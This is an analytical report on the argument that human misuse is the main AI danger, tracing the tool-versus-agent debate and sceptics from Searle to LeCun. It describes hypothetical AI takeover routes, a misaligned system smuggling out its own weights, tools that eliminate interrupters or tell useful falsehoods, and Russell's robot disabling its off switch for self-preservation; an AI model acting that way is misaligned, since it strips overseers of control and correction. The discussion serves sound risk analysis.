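# Ranking misuse as the main AI danger because AI is expected to remain a tool

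## How doubt about independent AI leads to worry about its users

People who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who or what would cause it. Some think AI systems may come to act against human interests on their own. Others doubt that AI will ever act independently in that way, and many of them conclude that the real danger is people using AI to do harm. In this report, "the misuse-first ranking" refers to their conclusion that deliberate misuse is the most likely or most serious source of catastrophe from AI.

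*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), by the technology journalist Carl Franzen, gives perhaps the plainest recent version of this argument. Franzen wrote the column for the news site VentureBeat that September, after two weeks of alarm. A researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and a senior Anthropic scientist had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If he is wrong, he expects people to fight back with the help of other powerful AIs. He worries more about "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another", and takes his clearest evidence from the conduct of the Trump administration.

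### The terms

Four sources of harm come up throughout this debate.

- Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with the help of AI. A hacker might have an AI system help attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned user involved. A system might give its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be wrong.
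- An accident is unintended harm from a malfunction or from careless deployment. An AI system running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Systemic risk, also called structural risk, is large-scale harm from many ordinary uses of AI added together. If AI favours big companies, a market could end up as a monopoly without anyone having broken a rule.

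The examples of the hacker, the wrong answers and the power grid come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of method from the AI company Google DeepMind. The monopoly example comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse left out structural harm.

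Other authors categorize the risks differently. Shah and colleagues count an act as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. That excludes a government or company that builds a system to do harm, whereas Franzen worries about people who train AI for destruction as well as people who use AI that others built. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses only three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Some cases fit two categories. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

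Tool AI answers a question or performs a bounded task on request and pursues nothing further, as a translation program does. An agent chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. A system that spends the night rewriting a program because its user asked for that is an agent, and so is a system pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. People who doubt "independent" AI usually have the second kind of system in mind, and switching between that meaning and the broader category of agents can make an argument seem stronger or weaker than it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes misuse as humans using AI as a tool to cause harm, but a person can also direct an agent to cause harm.

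Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. A US bill of September 2026, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower bar. It counts a system as superintelligence if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the concept incoherent as people usually conceive it.

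### The argument, step by step

Franzen does not lay his reasoning out in premises, and people who share his view rarely do. A fair reconstruction runs like this:

1. A catastrophe from AI needs an agent that pursues it.
2. AI systems will not be agents of that kind.
3. So only human beings can be.
4. So deliberate misuse by human beings ranks first among the dangers of AI.

"Pursues" has to cover more than wanting the catastrophe for its own sake. An agent that seized power over humanity for another purpose, knowing what this would do to people, would also count. Otherwise, the first premise would by definition rule out AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will.

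In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a closely related argument from what critics of extinction warnings had told newspapers and interviewers. They call it the "Argument from Human Frailty", where frailty means human limitations in general, from ignorance and wishful thinking to recklessness and malice. The argument holds that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with such frailty, that society has good reasons to work against frailty anyway, and that AI takeover scenarios therefore deserve few resources of their own. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why a society could not work on both. They add that preventing the relevant human failures may require studying takeover scenarios to learn which failures matter most.

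The misuse-first argument is narrower, because it names malice alone. This makes it more informative and also easier to refute.

### Four reasons to think AI will not be such an agent

Almost all the disagreement is over the claim that AI systems will not pursue a catastrophe. People who doubt that AI will act independently give at least four arguments for this claim, and different evidence would undermine each one.

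One argument against independent AI is that AI cannot have goals at all. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, says something close to this in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He calls it nonsense that AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe humanity out. He would rather the public debate dealt with near-term risks, and the interview goes on to cover cybersecurity and product liability. His objection rules out a machine uprising of the kind seen in films. It is less clear that it rules out misalignment, because the standard account of that danger, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, doesn't require AI to come alive. In that account, people specify an objective badly, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he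 touched turn to gold, and a capable system carries it out.

Franzen grants that AI may have goals but denies that it will want power over people or wish them harm. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual objection is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. An AI cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and it can generally do more of the task with more resources, so it could have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources even with no desire for power. The main question is whether great capability brings decent values with it. Franzen's column assumes that it does.

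A third group accepts that AI may be capable, and may even have bad aims, but expects that people will not give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor belong to this group because they see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. So does Gyges, whose newsletter essay *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (November 2026) points out that current AI needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans around the clock, and that people turn off a system if they become unhappy with it. Swoboda and colleagues think such arguments underestimate a superintelligence, which could earn money on financial markets or impersonate people to get what it needs. Gyges replies that no existing AI can secure its own power supply and spare parts, which is a fair point about the present. But the expectation that people will not give future AI power is a forecast of how companies and governments will behave,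 and we cannot settle it by studying the machines alone.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is an example of how easily someone who doubts the danger of independent AI can come to rank misuse first. In 2016 he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023, Swoboda and colleagues note, he did think AI posed an existential risk, but mainly through malicious use.

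People who take the last route accept that AI could become a dangerous agent but say that nobody should build it as one. Writing in 2019 about an imagined all-powerful doomsday computer, the psychologist Steven Pinker advised, "don't build one." The bill from Sanders and Casar would turn similar advice into law, with up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent its prohibitions. But this advice justifies predicting that AI will not become such an agent only if everyone able to build one complies. Somebody who wants superintelligence banned because it might disempower humanity does not regard misuse as the only danger, and would rank it first only if the ban worked.

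### Harm that nobody pursues

Even if one of these routes succeeds completely, the ranking does not follow, because the first premise is false as it stands. Accidents and systemic harms can happen without an agent who intends them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all, and so contributed to a war that many historians attribute largely to defensive moves and uncertainty. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how trains could make a war more likely even when they ran as planned and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and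 submarines, the other could feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting.

Their other main case is smaller and better documented. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Although nobody involved wanted anyone to die, engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

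A case from September 2026 comes closer to catastrophe. According to *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had described a Chinese ship carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The AI had made this up. American military planes were apparently already in the air, preparing to attack, before human intelligence caught the error. In the words CNN quoted, the episode "almost started a war". Johnstone's newsletter presents the case as support for the view that the biggest threat from AI is powerful people abusing others. The example fits that view poorly because the people in command were acting on a false report that they believed, so the danger came from an accident.

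Cases like these lead some people to reject the split between accident and misuse. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant interprets another as saying that most of the probability of an existential catastrophe may come from negligent but unintended events. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replies that people discussing product risks already use "accident" for failures that somebody deserves blame for, as with Boeing's 737 MAX. The definition of accident given above follows that usage and includes careless deployment. Whether or not carelessness is called an accident, it differs from malice, and the misuse-first argument does not address it.

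A defender could try to repair the premise by calling carelessness a form of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues describe the problem with this kind of move when they discuss human frailty. If tracing decisions back far enough turns every counterexample into a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI.

A better way to repair the argument is to add the premise that unintended harm will stay below the level of catastrophe. Shah and colleagues argue for part of this premise. They say that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They therefore expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, though they concede that the record looks good partly because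 "severe" is a high bar. This is a reasonable argument about mistakes, although the Uber engineers show that competition can lead companies to switch safety engineering off. It does not extend to systemic risk. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks, which they call a much bigger category, out of their paper because each may need its own remedy and a developer can do little about them. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known defenders of the tool view, go further and say that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones, including misuse.

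### Moving up a list

The other gap would remain even if accidents and systemic harms were negligible. Ruling out one danger shows which danger ranks next, but not how large that next danger is.

Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe through misalignment at 5% and through misuse at 1%, and then becomes convinced that AI will never be an independent agent. Misuse now ranks first because their estimate for misalignment has fallen, but they still put the chance of catastrophe through misuse at 1%. The world looks safer to them than before. It would be a mistake for them to become more worried about misuse, unless they had also learned something about misuse.

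People who doubt that independent AI agents will come about are also seldom certain. Let *p* be the probability that such agents come about, *q* the probability of catastrophe if they do, and *m* the probability of catastrophe through misuse. Catastrophe through misuse is more likely only if *m* is greater than *p* × *q*. If *m* is 1% and *q* is 25%, *p* has to be below 4%, so the doubter must be more than 96% sure that independent agents won't come about. A lower *q* or a higher *m* reduces the certainty required, so the ranking depends on estimates of *q* and *m* as well as on doubt about agents.

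Some reasons for doubt also lower *m*. If AI systems cannot follow a plan over many steps, a terrorist cannot rely on them to carry out a long one. The expectation that people will not give AI power has a different weakness, because a malicious user is the sort of person who would give an AI system the access that careful institutions withhold.

Evidence about the size of the misuse risk has to come from misuse itself: who wants to do harm, what AI adds to their abilities and what stands in their way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly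 deadlier than any known. For everyday crime such as scams and blackmail, Bengio and colleagues find that the harm is well documented but systematic data on its extent are scarce.

None of this evidence depends on AI remaining a tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI agents with general intelligence would pose a catastrophic risk if misaligned and a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse if aligned, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a murderous user, unless something else stops it. On their account, a person can fully expect AI to become an independent agent and still greatly fear misuse.

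## 2012 to 2019: the proposal to build tools instead of agents

The misuse-first argument depends on AI systems not being agents that could pursue a catastrophe. One way to ensure this is to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for doing so in May 2012, when he explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

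The Singularity Institute expected that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky took this to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute thought the machine would maximise a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and that nobody would be able to stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that even a carefully checked attempt had a more than 90% chance of ending badly, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine.

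### Google Maps as a model

His example was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It works roughly like this:

1. The user enters a destination.
2. The program works out several possible routes.
3. It scores each route on factors such as distance and likely traffic.
4. It displays the best-scoring route in a form that the user can easily understand.
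5. The user follows the route, changes the settings and tries again, or ignores the suggestion.

Karnofsky argued that a tool's behaviour as a whole is not aimed at maximising any single quantity, so the tool has no reason to trick anyone. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a program that only does the calculation. Karnofsky believed that this was possible with most or all modern software, and concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

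He did not say agents were impossible. He hoped people would use a tool to study what an agent would do before building the agent, and he thought a powerful enough tool might solve most of the institute's problem.

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier, in a phone call and a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. The emails already make the step from tool AI to misuse explicit. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a general version of Google Maps in which the user could enter "become powerful" as the destination. Both thought it would be dangerous. Karnofsky was "more worried about a human using it to gain control of the world" than about the machine serving some senseless goal. He wrote that a greedy owner would ask for superweapons at once, and that the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such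 a machine would probably win. He expected it to be safe if its owner meant well and accepted checks and balances from other people.

This is better than an argument by elimination, because Karnofsky gave a reason to fear misuse in its own right. The tool's first owner would gain a lead from even a day's head start. But that reason depends on the tool being enormously powerful, so people who doubt that AI will ever be that capable can't use it.

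In 2012 he also addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer who did so would be acting out of shortsighted greed, and would be unlikely to use any theory of Friendliness the institute offered. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Here too a person is to blame for taking the risk, but if the agent then does something the programmer never wanted, the harm comes from misalignment rather than misuse.

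Tallinn worried mainly that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. Somebody could write a trivial "master" program that queried the tool for the best next action, carried it out and repeated the process. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such an extension would probably be easy, but he doubted that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded human. He had earlier remarked that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though companies have since put driverless taxis on the road.

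### Trouble inside the tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered on its behalf in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). One of Karnofsky's emails had briefly sketched the tool as a program that would interpret what the user wants, go through all possible actions, predict and score the outcome of each, and report the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch didn't explain how the program would understand the user's wishes, predict consequences, find a good plan without examining every possible one, or explain the result. He thought a team building an agent would face much the same problems, so either project would need much the same specialists.

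He used the Rubik's Cube to show what planning involves. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in at most 20. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new methods, not by running the brain's ordinary planning faster. To improve on their solutions, a tool would have to do original research and write its own code, which a route finder does not do.

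Explaining the result is no easier. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. Designers could score the tool on whether its users end up with accurate beliefs, but Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how that might fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which makes the report accurate and ends the disease at no cost. Scoring the tool on good outcomes instead would reward it for telling people useful falsehoods.

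Nobody in that example is malicious, and the tool only displays words. If Yudkowsky was right, keeping AI a tool removes less of the danger of misalignment than the misuse-first argument requires.

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact proposal. He suggested that a program could compute the plan of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, and print it instead of carrying it out. People could question the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then implement it by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes its predictions by combining a huge range of programs, with no fixed way of representing things in the world, so nobody would know what the plan was about. AIXI also can only aim at patterns in its own sensory input, not at anything outside itself.

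That rules out AIXI as an example, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's underlying point that people can inspect a plan before anything irreversible happens. Inspection does protect people as long as they understand the plan. The protection weakens as plans become too complicated for them, and those are the plans for which they would most want a superhuman adviser.

Yudkowsky also disputed the forecast that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars apply stability control without the driver's, and factory robots move without anyone reviewing a proposal first. He argued that people overestimate how much software requires their approval because the part that requires it is the part they see.

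### Oracles and the people who question them

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed these ideas in a wider scheme of AI types. An oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes and a sovereign acts in the world under an open-ended mandate. Bostrom treated tools separately, as software that its makers do not intend to be an agent, and thought their apparent safety might be an illusion.

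His reasoning appears in passages quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016 and revised since. If programmers specify only what counts as success and leave the software to find a solution, then on a hard problem the software has to plan its own search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. One of the plans likely to succeed may begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt, "such as human beings". If the software carries out that plan, the result could be an existential catastrophe, even though its makers only wanted an answer.

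This exposes a gap in Karnofsky's distinction. His tool does not act on its recommendations, but it still has to calculate them, and a sufficiently capable program might treat the outside world as a means of calculating. Tallinn had raised the same worry on the phone in 2011. The danger depends on what the program can reach, since software on a sealed machine cannot buy computers. Karnofsky's answer was to hold the data fixed, or to allow only a few predetermined, safe ways of collecting more. That would do a good deal to block Bostrom's scenario, but it would also make the tool less useful than a rival that could look things up.

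Bostrom instead thought that if tools need such powerful searches to replace agents, it would be better to design the system as an agent from the start, because its programmers could then see more easily which criteria would determine what it does.

He also considered an oracle that works exactly as intended. It would be a source of immense power, and its operator might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else without any legitimate claim to it and without using it for the common good. He added that using an oracle could be extremely dangerous for the operator herself. Much could depend on which questions she asks, in what order, and how she reports and spreads the answers. One precaution he considered was an oracle that refuses to answer whenever it predicts the answer would have catastrophic consequences.

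Bostrom wrote that an operator might use an oracle to seize power, which would be misuse, or ruin herself by asking it a badly chosen question, which would be an accident. He listed both alongside the danger that the machine itself would get out of control. Unlike Karnofsky in his emails, he did not suggest that the human operator was the greater worry.

### A trading adviser and a trading agent

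Even a perfectly safe tool would be of limited help if people preferred to buy agents. Tallinn had already suggested to Karnofsky that rival groups would face pressure to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Branwen developed this into an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the unchanged parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others.

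Suppose a program recommends share trades to a person, who approves or rejects each one. The program needs five seconds to find a trade, and the person needs five seconds to decide. The same program could instead run as an agent that places the orders itself. The table shows the time per trade in both arrangements as engineers make the program faster.

| Program's time | Adviser plus person | Agent | Advantage of the agent |
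|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 times as fast |
| 0.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 11 times as fast |
| 0.05 seconds | 5.05 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 101 times as fast |

The person accounted for half of the adviser's time at the start, so improving the program can at most double the adviser's speed, while the agent has no such limit. As the AI improves, keeping a person involved therefore leaves the adviser further behind the agent, and at some point a firm may choose the agent even if its trades are somewhat worse. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system ran up ruinous losses in 2012. He argues that a firm in that business can't have many people checking orders, so when something goes wrong, it is hard for anyone to step in before the money is gone.

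Keeping a person in the loop can make decisions worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the person was by then making the team worse.

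Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose a trading program has to locate a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a signal predicts a rise in price. If it learns from randomly chosen past cases, it needs on the order of 100 of them to find the threshold to within 1%. If it can choose which case to examine, it tests the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats. Seven tests are enough, because halving the interval seven times leaves less than one hundredth of it. In general, the number of examples needed falls from being proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, to being proportional to log(1/ε).

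A trading agent could also place a small order to see how the market responds, whereas an adviser that learns only from old records has to guess. Branwen's own example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that had never occurred in human games.

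He adds a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so it does as well as a tool where actions don't help and better where they do. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The economic argument seems stronger than the one about learning. Branwen uses "action" for almost any choice a system makes, including which part of a sentence a translation program focuses on and how long it computes. Those choices improve performance, but a translation program that makes them is still a tool in the ordinary sense. AlphaGo chose moves in millions of games during its training and never had a goal outside the game. The fact that systems learn better when they make choices does not show that the finished product has to act in the wider world.

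### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, based his account of advanced AI on that separation between how engineers develop a system and what the system does afterwards. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI would become superhuman as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. He called this collection comprehensive AI services.

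His standard example is translation. A superb translator might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, and a system could have all of that knowledge at a superhuman level, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. If engineers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only for translating.

Developing new AI is a collection of tasks too, and Drexler expected people to automate these one by one. AI could therefore speed up its own improvement without any single system rewriting itself. His proposal left room for agents such as self-driving cars, which he saw as products that the services make possible. But he thought general-purpose agents with goals of their own "offer no compelling value".

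He also answered the economic argument. He accepted that competition can favour handing decisions to AI in what he called tactical actions, where speed often matters. High-speed share trading would be an example. In strategic planning, he thought quality mattered more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options, so senior decision makers would probably choose to keep their authority.

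Drexler wrote in his preface that problems about what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and that his work implicitly highlights "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". This comes close to ranking misuse first, but he did not go that far. He expected advanced services to empower people who intend harm, in both foreseeable and unforeseeable ways, and also to help others detect them and defend against them. He did not estimate which effect would be larger. Alongside misuse, he listed the disruption of jobs and privacy, addictive products, and the chance that linked services would start to behave like an agent nobody designed. He also thought it possible, even likely, that somebody would build an agent with an open-ended goal such as making money, and he called the resulting problems particularly difficult.

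Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that development would stop there. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that it is harder to make sure more powerful services are safe, but harder to combine less powerful ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

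He gave his own essay as an example of work that does not divide into services. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and he could not see where one service would hand over to another. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so a single system that learns new tasks quickly may be cheaper than hundreds of specialised ones.

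Ngo did not expect senior decision makers to keep their authority either. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, a company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate services would then merge into one system, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In this scenario, ordinary commercial decisions could lead to misalignment or a concentration of power without anyone intending harm.

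Ngo thought that a collection of services would be significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. He still wanted technical researchers to concentrate on agents, partly because he expected people to build them eventually and did not trust global coordination to prevent this. He also pointed out, using illustrative figures, that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes more risk (5 percentage points) than cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths (4.5 points). He was less confident in this recommendation than in his other conclusions.

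### What people bought

As of December 2026, companies sell AI agents to businesses and the general public, and customers let them write software and use websites with little supervision. Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. He acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents, but he correctly expected the pressure towards them to persist.

Drexler expected little demand for unified systems, but the agents on sale mostly run on general models that can translate, program and plan, which is closer to what Ngo described. His forecast did better on how these agents are used. People usually give them a bounded job and decide for themselves which jobs are worth doing, and companies adapt general models to particular roles.

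The argument about learning has a more mixed record. Language models learned much of their general ability by predicting text, without acting on anything, and for some years people used them mainly to answer questions. Karnofsky's default picture fitted those years quite well. Developers trained the models extensively to carry out tasks only later. Branwen himself notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could already imitate agents after learning from text alone, which made him take more seriously the idea that a tool might contain a planner. Some researchers still hope to keep the abilities without the agency. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, proposed a "non-agentic" AI in 2025.

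The market for agents leaves open whether AI will ever pursue aims of its own, since customers pay for systems that pursue the customers' aims. But it weakens one reassurance about misuse, which is that when AI only gave advice, a criminal had to read the advice and carry out every step. That made the criminal a bottleneck, like the person who approves the trades. An agent does this work for the criminal, just as it does for the trading firm.

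## 2014 to early 2025: sceptics who said machines have no will to power

Karnofsky and Drexler thought people could avoid much of the danger by building tools. Other writers doubted there was much danger to avoid, arguing that a machine, however capable, has no wish to rule anyone. They wrote mostly for newspapers and magazines, often in answer to Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide public in 2014. Some added that people worried them more than machines did.

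### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books in October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". Searle had argued since 1980 that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to send back. If the book is good enough, they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle held that a computer is always in this man's position.

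In the review, Searle used this as a reason not to fear AI. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, quotes the main passage. Searle wrote that fear of a superintelligence with malicious motives is justified only if the malice is real, and that malice requires consciousness. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". This is the most thorough form of the claim that AI cannot have goals.

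Even if Searle is right about minds, it is hard to see why that should make anyone safer. In one of his examples, he denied that IBM's computer Deep Blue had literally played chess, since it was not conscious of playing, but it still beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The mathematician Olle Häggström develops this point in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* Chess programs adjust how they value positions by playing large numbers of fast games against themselves. A program might learn in this way to value having two rooks on the same file when the pawns have a certain structure. It would then keep moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström is willing to reserve the word "desire" for conscious beings and call this a "z-desire", with z for zombie, but the opponent faces the same moves either way. He sees no reason why a far more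 capable program could not form a z-desire to get rid of people who stood in the way of its task.

Software has already caused harm without malice on a smaller scale. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, whose trading programs lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes because they efficiently did something their programmers had not intended.

Searle made one exception. He could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. Peter Levine's summary of the review, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, makes the more general claim that computers endanger us only insofar as people misuse them, as people can misuse other tools. This is close to the misuse-first argument, but Searle's example counts against it. His imagined robots have no beliefs or desires, yet they would seek out and kill people because a programmer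 instructed them to. If an instruction can make a mindless machine that dangerous, so can a mistaken instruction, or a pattern of behaviour that the machine learned in training, as the chess program learned where to put its rooks.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote a 2014 blog post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", also assumed that a dangerous AI would have to be malevolent. His argument relied as much on timing. He cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had guessed no differently from anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows when it will come. He then wrote that, with spectacular luck, we would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. In a reply quoted by MIRI, Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, found it curious that Brooks could say everyone was guessing and then be so sure that the date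 was far off.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, repeated Searle's claim in 2023 without the philosophical argument. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published on the firm's site, a16z, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

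Chess programs are not alive either, and a company can own a program without controlling it. Knight Capital owned the programs that lost its money. Andreessen also complains that people who fear an AI takeover offer no testable hypothesis. It is reasonable to ask for one, but his own view is untestable too, because if only living things have goals, nothing a computer does could count as evidence that it has a goal.

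### Does it need a drive to dominate?

In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who fear AI's will to power confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in human beings, he argued, but an intelligence that somebody designed "needn't be saddled with ruthless megalomania". His argument did not depend on machines being mindless. He had earlier teased people who predicted AI doom for never considering that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no burning desire to dominate.

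Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, added to the biological argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that living things have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Even among animals, the link between intelligence and dominance is weak. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. They concluded that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

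Pinker, Zador and LeCun accept that AI may have goals but deny that it will want power. They are probably right that a craving for power is not part of intelligence itself, but an agent can have a reason to take power without craving it.

The reason is instrumental convergence, the fact that some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the thesis in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and Bostrom made it central to his book. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. There is a probability *p* that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, and doing so doesn't otherwise hinder the delivery, it delivers the coffee with probability 1. A robot that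 plans well and counts only coffee will therefore disable the switch whenever *p* is greater than zero, even if it has no fear of death or hostility towards anyone. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computers and influence wherever more of them would improve a machine's chance of achieving its goal.

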